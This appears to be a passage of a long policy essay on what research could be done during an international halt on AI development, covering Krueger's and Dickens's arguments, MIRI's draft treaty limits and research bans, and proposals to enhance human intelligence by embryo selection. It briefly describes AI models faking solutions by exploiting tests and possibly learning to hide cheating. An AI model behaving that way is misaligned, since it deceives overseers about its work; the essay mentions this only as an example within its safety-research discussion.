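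Elmore has also suggested that technical researchers start with the smallest models. She sees little reason to insist on the largest ones when people do not yet understand the smallest, and she would give theoretical work more room. If researchers exhausted every other approach, an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, could build the next model purely for study. Elmore does not claim technical expertise, but her suggestions are more specific than anything in PauseAI's treaty measures.

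### Krueger's burning house

Krueger founded the nonprofit Evitable to help society confront the risks of AI. In *What happens after we stop AI?* (2026) he takes up the questions that people want answered before they will consider stopping: what to do with the extra time, how to decide when to resume, what sort of future to aim for. If your house is burning down, he replies, you put out the fire before you think about whether to go on living there. His argument has roughly four premises:

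1. AI development is an emergency. Krueger makes this case in *Stop AI*, where he argues that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, and that the existing plans for staying in control of it might work but nobody can count on them.
2. In an emergency, people should stop the damage before they plan anything else.
3. People can stop AI without agreeing on what comes next.
4. It is better to settle those questions afterwards. Everyone should have a say in them, many people first need to learn more about AI, and the answers would divide people who can agree on stopping.

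So the choice of research can wait. MIRI takes a similar view, that people who disagree about the future can still agree to stop.

Krueger does leave room for research. In his longer version of the comparison, the householder puts out the fire, checks that nothing is still smouldering, assesses the damage, works out why the fire started and how to prevent another, and only then decides whether to turn the burner back on. Much of AI safety research would belong to the fourth step, working out causes and prevention. Krueger puts that step before any restart but declines to choose the research now.

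The fourth premise is a good political argument. The third is only partly true, because some decisions about the freeze are also decisions about research. If a treaty made companies delete their newest models, nobody could study those models later. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits different experiments from a limit of 10²⁵. Safety teams at the laboratories would need salaries and computers from the first week, or they would find other jobs. The treaty's drafters have to decide these things, and will decide them badly if nobody has thought about what researchers need.

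Krueger is more interested in social reform than in technical progress. He wants a public reckoning with how people came so close to disaster, and processes that set the pace and direction of AI according to the collective interest instead of competitive pressure. He also wants better collective decision-making and "collective sense-making", because he thinks failures of both are at the core of the AI race. This preference is unusual for someone in his field, but it follows from his diagnosis, because if competition caused the danger, a technical solution would not stop companies from creating another.

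Krueger's most concrete suggestion is a bill of rights for the information age. It would give people the right to talk to a person when they deal with a large company, appeal to a human against important decisions, avoid manipulative technology, and be paid when AI companies use their data. A legislature could draft most of these rights, and an inspector could check the first by phoning companies and counting how often a person answers. EU data protection law already lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention, which suggests that such laws are feasible. But the EU passed that law without a freeze, and none of these rights would help anyone judge whether a new model is safe. "Collective sense-making" is vague, like the adjectives in the 2023 letter.

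### What delay is worth by itself

Krueger's argument works best if a freeze is worth having even when nobody uses the time well. A rough calculation shows when that would be so. Let p be the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone soon after development goes ahead. Let b be the extra value of a year with safe advanced AI and c the yearly cost of the freeze, both as fractions of an ordinary year of life. A freeze of T years then changes the expected value, in ordinary years per person, by

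T × [p − (1 − p)b − c] + Δ × V,

where Δ is the amount by which the freeze lowers p, and V is the value of all the years that follow. The first term is the value of delay by itself. The second is the value of whatever people learn or put right in the meantime.

Suppose that b is 0.5 and c is 0.05. Delay by itself is worthwhile only if p is above about 37%. PauseAI's *FAQ* gives the average estimate of a very bad outcome as 30% among AI safety researchers and 14% among AI researchers in general. At 30%, each person would lose the equivalent of one ordinary year from a ten-year freeze in which nobody learned anything. If people could otherwise expect forty more years with advanced AI (V is 60), the freeze would have to lower the risk by 1.7 percentage points to break even. At 14%, the risk would have to fall by nearly 6 points, to about 8%.

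These results depend heavily on b, which nobody knows. If safe AI would make a year only a fifth better, the threshold falls to about 21%, so delay is worthwhile at a 30% chance of catastrophe. The same thresholds apply to a permanent halt, because it has no second term. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, as many supporters of a halt do, can therefore reasonably want a halt even without a research plan.

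For a temporary freeze, the second term matters more, especially to people who count future generations. Counting them makes V so large that almost everything depends on Δ. Ordinary safety research, better laws and a better-informed public might all lower the risk, even without a planned programme. But the risk could also rise. In its answers to objections, PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing, who calculated that if the price-performance of chips kept doubling every two and a half years, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. Developers could use all of that extra speed as soon as the freeze ended. PauseAI proposes freezing hardware progress too, which would raise c.

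A reader of Krueger's *Stop AI* took his plan to mean dismantling the whole supply chain for AI computing, and feared that society would lose its ability to make technological progress. Whether a freeze would do less harm than it prevents depends on how much computing it would take away and for how long.

### Dickens on the problems that remain after alignment

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who favours a pause, doubts that research could settle everything that matters, even if people had a plan for it. He lists eight "post-alignment problems" that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their developers intended. They include misuse, the welfare of AI systems, the treatment of animals, permanent mass unemployment and the risk that humanity gets its ethics wrong.

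The usual response is to write a research agenda and fund people to work on it. Dickens thinks this will fail if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Researchers cannot tell how much progress they are making on these problems or how much work remains, and comparable questions in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years. There are also eight problems, and a mistake about any one could be catastrophic. If researchers had an 80% chance of solving each problem, and the chances were independent, they would have about a 17% chance of solving them all.

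He considers four alternatives to direct research:

- studying which research topics would help with all the problems at once
- pausing until people know how to solve them
- building roughly human-level AI first and using it to work on them
- steering a superintelligence towards solving them itself

On balance he prefers the pause, partly because AI companies work on alignment but mostly ignore the other problems. He concedes that most people do not care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they might not use the pause to think about either, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than they would.

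If he is right that 300 years brought little progress, ten more would probably not bring much either. A pause that had to last until people had solved these problems would in practice be a halt, unless philosophical progress became much faster. His argument also bears on Krueger's wish to give everyone a say. A democratic process would represent the people who might lose their jobs, but not animals or AI systems, which have no vote.

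Some of Dickens's readers thought him too pessimistic. One argued that if humans could solve these problems, human-level AI systems could too. Dickens doubts this because developers train AI on tasks where they can judge the answer, and nobody knows how to judge philosophical work well enough. The computer engineer Wei Dai also thinks solving such problems directly is very hard, and suggests that philosophers could instead make them easier for AI researchers and decision-makers to understand. This task is smaller, but people could start it immediately and check whether it had worked by asking the decision-makers to explain the problem.

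### The case against choosing later

Critics raised the lack of a plan early on. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's overview of the 2023 debate about pausing, describes an immediate pause as a poor way to buy time, because alignment research goes better with more advanced models and social and political preparation depends on "some kind of plan".

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has since made a more serious objection. He thinks the world can pause only a few times, and that an international pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help substantially with the research. He would therefore rather have one in two years than now. If people saw nothing useful come out of an early pause, they might refuse a later one, and by his estimate a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful. Davidson calls these views tentative, and he supports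 efforts to bring a pause closer. If he is right, though, an unplanned freeze could use up the political will that a well-planned one would need.

One reply to Davidson was that there can be more than one pause. The first would set up the inspections and set a precedent, making the next one easier. Davidson accepted that this might happen. Neither side has much evidence, because no government has yet frozen AI development.

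Krueger makes an exception to his rule: he would worry about what happens after a freeze if uncertainty about that prevented the freeze. One reader of his post thought it might. The reader wrote that stopping AI with no plan was bad policy, given how widely people already use it and how much money they have invested, and that a campaign that only promises to make things worse more slowly will not rally many people. PauseAI cites polls that suggest otherwise, in which 64% to 69% of Americans favour a pause. But it is easy to support a pause in a poll, and governments that had to pay for one would probably ask what they would get in return.

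PauseAI answers that its pause ends when a condition is met, so time cannot run out before the researchers are ready. That would largely meet Davidson's objection if governments adopted the proposal as written, but PauseAI expects a political compromise and warns that the wrong one could be worse than no pause. A compromise could easily include an end date, and researchers who had not chosen their work beforehand would then spend part of a short freeze choosing it.

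A treaty could keep Krueger's order and still limit this risk by setting up an organisation on the first day and giving it a fixed period to specify the conditions for resuming development. Governments would not have to agree on a research plan before they stopped, but they would know who had to produce the conditions and by when.

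## What research MIRI's draft treaty would allow

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty would set up an international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, to track chips, approve training runs and decide which research is legal. The United States and China would oversee it through an Executive Council, and either country could veto its decisions. MIRI describes the numbers in the draft as best guesses that need further study, but they are precise enough for a reader to work out what a particular research group could do.

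### Limits on training and chips

| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Any training run up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval necessary |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
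| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second. Training covers any process that adjusts an AI's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A team planning a training run in the monitored range would have to submit all its code and data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the team could use only techniques on the Technical Body's whitelist. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if it saw worrying behaviour.

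It could also grant exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars. An exempt run could go above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and smaller runs could get a presumption of approval. In its summary, MIRI describes exempt runs as specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". Evaluators would need an exemption to find out, for example, how dangerous a model could become with a lot of further training. This could be the treaty's most useful clause for safety researchers, but MIRI gives no criteria for an exemption and no deadline for deciding on one.

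### One alignment group with sixteen chips

Suppose that an alignment group at a university owns sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It wants to train its own models, and follows a common rule of thumb that a model should see about 20 tokens of text for each of its N weights. The formula for training compute then becomes

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N ≈ √(FLOP / 120).

With 10²² FLOP, the group can train a model with about 9 billion weights on 180 billion tokens. With 10²⁴, it could train one with about 91 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens. A hundred times as much compute makes the model only ten times larger because the amount of text also grows tenfold.

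In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% use, the group's cluster performs

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A cluster at the treaty's chip limit reaches 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in five years. MIRI's figures are 7.3 days for 10²² and two years for 10²⁴, because it assumes that the chips run at 50% of capacity and use less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. MIRI chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. People with undeclared chips could reach the monitored range, but a prohibited run would take them impractically long.

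The group could therefore train about twenty 9-billion-parameter models a year without telling anyone. That is enough for scientific experiments, such as varying one part of the training data at a time to see which parts make a model more likely to cheat.

But these would be small models. MIRI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that of DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10²⁴. All three are open-weight models above the prohibited level. The group's largest unmonitored model would use 1/500 to 1/300 as much compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers could keep using these, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

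Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one. For an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, 10²² FLOP is enough for about 4 billion tokens of further training, and 10²³ for about 40 billion. The blind test with planted flaws used only 10 million tokens per copy.

The group would run into memory limits before FLOP limits. Ordinary training takes about sixteen bytes per weight instead of one, because the chips also have to store the corrections to each weight and running averages of those corrections. Sixteen H100s could therefore hold at most 80 billion weights during training. To fine-tune the larger model, the group would have to train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, or rent chips at a monitored facility.

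The chip limit also applies to chips that merely share a building. For example, MIRI counts three servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, as a cluster above the limit. Three professors who each kept one of those servers there would have to send their chips to a monitored facility. The professors would still own the chips and could use them remotely, which MIRI compares to cloud computing.

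That would be a mild inconvenience for most experiments, but it could become a serious one under some of the inspection methods that Scher (2026) lists as candidates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. One method is to restrict chips to running only approved models. Interpretability researchers often alter a model to see what changes, and they might make hundreds of altered copies in a week.

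### Why the treaty also restricts research

Limits on chips and FLOP would not stay effective for decades by themselves. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. At that rate, three years from now sixteen H100s could do what takes 432 (16 × 3³) today, and inspectors would have to lower the sixteen-chip limit to less than one chip to provide the same protection. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own.

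Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI "toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training across scattered sites, or of evading the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify each restricted project as controlled or banned. Researchers could carry out controlled research if they let officials monitor and review it. Coalition governments would have to prohibit anyone from conducting, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Article VIII explicitly permits and encourages work on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

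Alignment and interpretability appear in neither list. They are presumably legal, because the article restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. But unlike drug research, they are not explicitly permitted.

Much important research needs little computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A group with a legal, unmonitored cluster could make a discovery that weakened the whole treaty, so the treaty would depend heavily on its legal definition of banned research. That definition is one of the least finished parts of the plan. Scher lists 28 ways to check that people obey a research ban but leaves open what the ban should cover.

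### How common safety work would fare

MIRI has not sorted safety research into legal categories, but its articles imply roughly the following:

| Safety work | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the activations of an existing open-weight model | Allowed | Involves no training |
| Testing a model's behaviour with known kinds of prompt | Allowed | Involves no training |
| Planting a flaw by fine-tuning, up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed | Below the monitored level |
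| Applying a known safety-training method to an existing model with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Monitored | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Trying a new safety-training method above 10²² FLOP | Barred at first | The method is not yet on the whitelist |
| Training a new frontier model to study how it fails | Barred | Exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, unless exempt |
| Inventing a safety-training method in small experiments | Unclear | The method may also raise general capability |
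| Finding better ways to draw out a model's hidden abilities | Unclear | The same technique makes the model more useful |
| Designing a new kind of AI that people can understand | Unclear | Restrictions may extend to other kinds of AI |

Even work in the first row can cross a limit. Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many features, in the hope that a person can understand each one. If an activation consists of 10,000 numbers and the autoencoder has a million features, it needs about 20 billion weights, and training it on ten billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. With ten million features, training takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and would need approval from two governments, even though the autoencoder couldn't be used as a chatbot. Whether it counts as an AI depends on the definition, which MIRI admits may be too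 broad. An exemption for interpretability tools would be an easy fix.

The whitelist is harder to fix. Scher notes that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. If safety methods do the same, researchers can find out whether a method works only by trying it in a large run, but the Technical Body would have to approve the method before anyone could try it. The treaty gives the Technical Body enough discretion to avoid this problem by approving a method for a single supervised experiment.

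Evaluators would face a different uncertainty, because the treaty might either allow or ban a clever prompting technique. They try to get the best possible performance out of a model to measure what it could do in the wrong hands. MIRI exempts prompting from its definition of methods for creating frontier models, but says in its notes that the research ban would have to cover advances in the algorithms that models use when they run.

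All of this assumes that people may run existing models freely. In August 2025, MIRI thought that running them would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that a model able to automate AI research would need controls on its use as well. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research when any treaty took effect. The strongest existing models, which safety researchers most want to study, would then have the tightest controls.

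### When a safety method also makes a model more capable

A programming model might solve 40 of 100 problems properly and fake another 20 by exploiting the tests. If an alignment group found a training method that stopped the cheating, the model might then solve 50 properly and fake none. Alignment researchers want exactly this result, but it would also make the model a better programmer.

Suppose that with earlier methods a developer would have needed 1.5 times as much compute to get to 50. At a threefold improvement each year, the group has produced

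log 1.5 / log 3 ≈ 0.37 years

of ordinary algorithmic progress, or between four and five months' worth. Article VIII applies to methods that reduce compute "dramatically", and a factor of 1.5 probably doesn't qualify. But if ten groups each found such a method and the gains multiplied, the total would be 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match an older one of 5.8 × 10²⁵, well above the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

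Officials who judged each method separately might approve all ten. If they kept a running total instead, they would eventually have to refuse a good safety method because of what earlier ones had added. MIRI doesn't say which they should do.

The method's usefulness to science would depend on how the Technical Body classified it. Under Article IX, each country would run a secure channel for researchers to report accidental discoveries of restricted methods. If the Technical Body then banned the method, the group could not publish it, and nobody else could check whether the model had really stopped cheating or had only learned to hide it. If the method were controlled instead, the work could continue. Scher suggests that the researchers could then register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. The resulting delay of a few months per paper would be tolerable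 during a halt of several decades.

MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea." It expects the restrictions to be fairly broad within AI but hopes they will do little damage to other fields. Some critics think safety and capability research cannot be separated at all, but Article VIII depends only on officials being able to tell most harmless methods from most dangerous ones. This is plausible for interpretability but much less so for new training methods.

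### Peaceful work for weapons scientists

The halt would also put many people out of work. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Scher guesses informally that making frontier research illegal would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If a fifth of the 5,000 staff moved to alignment, the field would gain 1,000 researchers, ten times as many as the Future of Life Institute counted worldwide in 2023.

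MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for Article IX. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in contact with colleagues abroad, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. MIRI uses this example to support monitoring where AI researchers work and to show that incentives can complement penalties.

MIRI uses the precedent only to show how to keep experts away from forbidden work. It doesn't propose a similar centre for AI researchers, or a budget or number of posts. Such a centre could hire former frontier engineers to do alignment research, and someone would then have to draw up a list of projects for them.

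The comparison is also imperfect because a weapons physicist can move to a field that has little to do with bombs, whereas an engineer who moves from capabilities to alignment keeps using the same models and many of the same techniques. Scher counts people as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles banned research, which would include many alignment researchers. Inspectors might interview them, install monitoring software on their computers or station auditors in their offices, and a serious violation could plausibly lead to prison. Some good engineers would probably prefer to work on medical AI, which the treaty encourages.

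### What MIRI says about alignment research during the halt

MIRI describes the work that the halt is meant to make time for in half a page of an appendix, in a document of more than fifty pages. It outlines six stages, which it calls hypothetical. In stage five, "Solving for ASI" (artificial superintelligence), the world works on the problems it must solve before anyone can build superintelligence safely. These probably include alignment, misuse, concentration of power, and social, economic and geopolitical upheaval, though MIRI adds that the list may change as people learn more. In stage six, the world puts the solutions into practice. MIRI separately lists steps that governments could take now, including recruiting safety researchers and funding evaluations. It does not specify in either place what alignment researchers should try first.

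The Technical Body would have seven divisions, for matters such as chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance, but none for alignment. Its head could create new divisions, so governments could add one for alignment without amending the treaty. The only research the Technical Body would have to lead is on better technology for monitoring chips. MIRI is much more specific about this research, and lists methods such as measuring a data centre's power use and rerunning the jobs its operator has declared. It also cites an estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and thinks engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years.

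An organization would need to judge when the halt could end. MIRI suggests several possible conditions, including an alignment field with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems" and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. A track record is a better test than a consensus alone, because people can inspect it, but someone would have to decide which problems count and how many years are enough.

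Researchers would have to earn that record on permitted models, but MIRI expects much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which the treaty forbids. A decade of success would be encouraging but might be weak evidence that researchers could align superintelligence. Another of MIRI's conditions is a cautious, globally monitored development project, which could build slightly stronger models for study. MIRI doesn't make clear whether the project would begin before or after the alignment problem was solved.

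Two of the treaty's four authors had left the same gap in a research agenda they published six months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The agenda lists about 400 questions, mainly about how to make a halt possible, such as where the world's chips are, how to monitor them, how to stop spies from stealing model weights, and whether the US president could legally stop AI development tomorrow. Barnett and Scher write that what to do during a long moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future", though they mention a cautious international project like CERN as one possibility.

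They ask which safety research should be ready to hand over to AI systems once those systems can automate it, but they ask this about a US government project racing to build superintelligence, a strategy they consider extremely dangerous. They ask no comparable question about the halt they recommend.

Barnett and Scher have a reasonable excuse for saying little about what researchers should do during a pause, since they work on governance and expect far more people to take up these questions once a pause has begun. MIRI knows the subject well, having spent most of its history on technical alignment before turning to policy in 2023. It probably says little because, as Barnett and Scher write, the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving the known problems with confidence. They think the halt may have to last for years, decades or even centuries.

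One of their questions is about other ways forward, such as improving human intelligence (MIRI's favoured use of the time), whole brain emulation, and new kinds of AI with better safety properties. Emulating a brain requires a detailed map of its wiring, and connectomics is the study of such maps. But MIRI's notes on Article VIII list connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields the treaty might later restrict.

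## MIRI's proposal to make human researchers smarter

MIRI's draft treaty could hold AI development back for decades. During that time, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, want biotechnologists to make some people considerably smarter so that these people can solve alignment while the halt lasts. This is usually called human intelligence augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

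### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares reason roughly as follows:

1. Alignment is solvable in principle, but humans are nowhere close to solving it.
2. Today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
3. An AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.
4. Modestly enhanced humans would still have human brains and emotions, so they would keep human motives.
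5. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice and correct their own errors.

MIRI concludes that governments should stop AI development first, and that a large number of enhanced researchers should then have years or decades to work. It thinks that if development continued, the AI industry would probably build a superintelligence long before these researchers were ready.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to the alchemists, who kept believing they had learned how to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do something should feel different from thinking you know, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them, but someone who builds a misaligned superintelligence may not get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want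 more people like Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data, decades before anyone could see its effect on satellite clocks.

The third premise would rule out using AI systems as alignment researchers, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A does. The fourth is plausible for small changes. Enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to design an aligned superintelligence, not superintelligent themselves. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for biotech researchers on the book's website, adds that people have some ability to tell who is kind. But ordinary human motives include ambition and greed, so the premise is reassuring only in comparison with an AI whose motives nobody understands.

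Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work and admit that they are not experts in the biology. They think enhancement is the most promising use of a halt that they know of, but they want humanity to invest in several others too.

### Why MIRI lost faith in today's researchers

MIRI began a new set of alignment projects in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that they had largely failed. When MIRI explained its turn to policy in 2024, it reported that he and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They thought people should first enhance themselves, for instance by uploading, and let smarter successors work on the problem. Others at MIRI differed in how much hope they had for this idea. By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about enhancement, they focused mainly on biotechnology.

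Soares also preferred enhancement because he thought regulators would find it hard to recognise when it had become safe to build advanced AI, whereas enhancement carries lower risks and has much clearer criteria for success. He has a point, because psychologists can test whether someone reasons better than before, but no one has an accepted test for whether a superintelligence is aligned. Regulators would still need such a test eventually, when the enhanced researchers asked for permission to build advanced AI.

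Yudkowsky has made the stronger claim that this civilisation would not solve alignment even with thirty to fifty years of hard work, because its academic institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. If he is right, most of the exit conditions in earlier proposals are unsafe, because they rely on a consensus of experts, who could agree and still be wrong, as the alchemists were. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and PauseAI both rely on such a consensus, and MIRI's own treaty lists one among its possible conditions.

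The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that if institutions cannot judge alignment research, policymakers cannot tell whether Yudkowsky is right about its difficulty. Dai also worried that MIRI would lose credibility if the field seemed to make progress over the following few years, whether or not the progress was real. A defender of MIRI's position replied that policymakers can at least learn that the problem is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. That is enough to justify caution, but it does not show that unenhanced people will fail to solve the problem.

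Another reader of the 2024 strategy thought MIRI was giving up too early. This reader estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show how rare the necessary talent is, but he was also an unenhanced human who solved a problem that a whole field was stuck on. His example supports training and funding more unusual researchers at least as well as it supports changing their genes.

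Even Soares had written earlier that alignment looked to him like a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He was worried because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. A long halt could correct that without biologically enhancing researchers, if someone paid people to work on those parts.

### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is the only one of these technologies already on sale. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and companies now sell polygenic scores for them, so parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Geneticists estimate these effects from the DNA of large numbers of adults.

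Compared with a random choice, the expected gain in IQ is

gain ≈ E(n) × r × 15/√2.

Here E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Dividing by √2 allows for the fact that genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the population. With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, r is √0.10 ≈ 0.32, and

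gain ≈ 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6 ≈ 5 points.

Published estimates differ mainly because they use different values of r. In *Embryo selection*, Gwern estimated that selecting with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 points, and that scores of this kind could gain at most 9. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, calculated a maximum of 6 points in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He used data on siblings because part of what a score predicts in the general population comes from family circumstances, which all the embryos of one couple share. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* notes that these family effects are largest for cognitive and educational traits.

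The strongest recent evidence for a better score comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a study of 4,642 pairs of British siblings. The new score explained 16.4% of the variance on a short reasoning test. Comparing siblings gave a correlation of about 0.36, which rose to 0.46 after the researchers corrected for the test's imprecision. Their company sells the score and would not publish the full method, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. However, a simpler score that the researchers built from public data supported their main conclusions.

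| Score | Share of IQ variance explained | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of 2016 (Gwern) | About 3% | 3 points |
| Existing scores (Gusev) | 4.9% | 4 points |
| Worked example above | 10% | 5 points |
| Upper limit from sibling data (Gusev) | 14% | 6 points |
| 2026 score, after correction for test error | 21% | 7 points |
| Upper limit (Gwern) | 33% | 9 points |

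Gusev notes that if the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average. He also thinks ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and that each additional embryo adds less to the gain, so doubling it would take about a thousand embryos.

A gain of 5 IQ points would matter more for a whole population than for one child. If every child gained 5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 160 would rise from about one in 32,000 to about one in 8,000. But that would require almost all parents to use IVF, and it would produce more people like today's best researchers, whom Yudkowsky and Soares consider not good enough.

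Doctors are still wary of the technology even for preventing disease. A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, found that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that professional societies have warned against using it yet. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, also from 2026, advises against using it alone as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because nobody knows its long-term effects on a child's health. Live Science (2026) reported that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that companies are under little obligation to disclose the studies behind their products.

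### Engineering eggs, sperm and embryos

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt online), is the most detailed survey of ways to make changes as large as MIRI has in mind. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average intelligence, which would correspond to an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been one. No test could measure such an IQ, because test designers would have nobody to compare the result with.

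Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering is the method that will work. It means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many of the variants associated with high intelligence. A laboratory could edit the variants into stem cells, assemble a genome from selected chromosomes, or use iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it shuffles the parents' genes. If biologists could trigger it in a dish, they could combine the best cells, shuffle their genes again and repeat this for many generations without anyone being born.

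Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.54/√2 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations. If later rounds worked equally well, nine or so would raise it by ten. The gain in IQ would then be

10 × r × 15,

or about 50 points with a score that explains 12% of the variance, which is the accuracy Benson-Tilsen assumes. With the 4.9% that Gusev gives for existing scores, the gain would be 33 points, and with the corrected figure for the 2026 score it would be 68. Even 68 points is less than five standard deviations, so reaching seven would take exceptional parents or a better score. Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates the cost at $100,000 and the laboratory work at a few months, once the technique exists.

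All these figures depend on the assumption that the effects of the variants keep adding up far outside the range in which geneticists measured them. Nobody has ever had a score ten standard deviations above the average, so the first children with such scores would be the test of that assumption.

The main technical obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. An egg and a sperm carry the marks that a healthy embryo needs, but a cell grown in a dish usually doesn't. Biologists do not fully understand which marks are necessary or how to restore them.

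Editing would require many changes to each cell because each variant has only a tiny effect. If an average edit added a fifth of a point, fifty points would take 250 edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of damaging the cell, only about 8% of cells would be undamaged after all 250. Laboratories could grow many stem cells and discard the damaged ones, but they cannot do this with cells in a living brain. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Many countries prohibit births from edited embryos.

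Even if a baby with a much higher IQ could be born next year, she would need roughly twenty years to grow up before she could do research. If the first attempt disappointed, researchers might not find out until the children were at school, and the next attempt would have to start again from birth. *New cause area*, which argues for funding such work, describes the hope of reaching a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50. Children born at the start of Plan A's ten-year slowdown would still be in primary school when it ended, so this approach needs a halt as long as MIRI's.

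Some advocates want the work to go ahead even without a halt. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* responds to the objection that there isn't enough time by arguing that nobody should be confident that human-level AI will arrive within fifteen years. After the progress of 2026, few people would want to rely on having that long. Yudkowsky and Soares do not, and they say that enhancement cannot succeed alongside continued AI development.

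### Enhancing adults

Enhancing living adults would save twenty years, and adults can consent. An institution could also choose researchers whose character and record it already knew.

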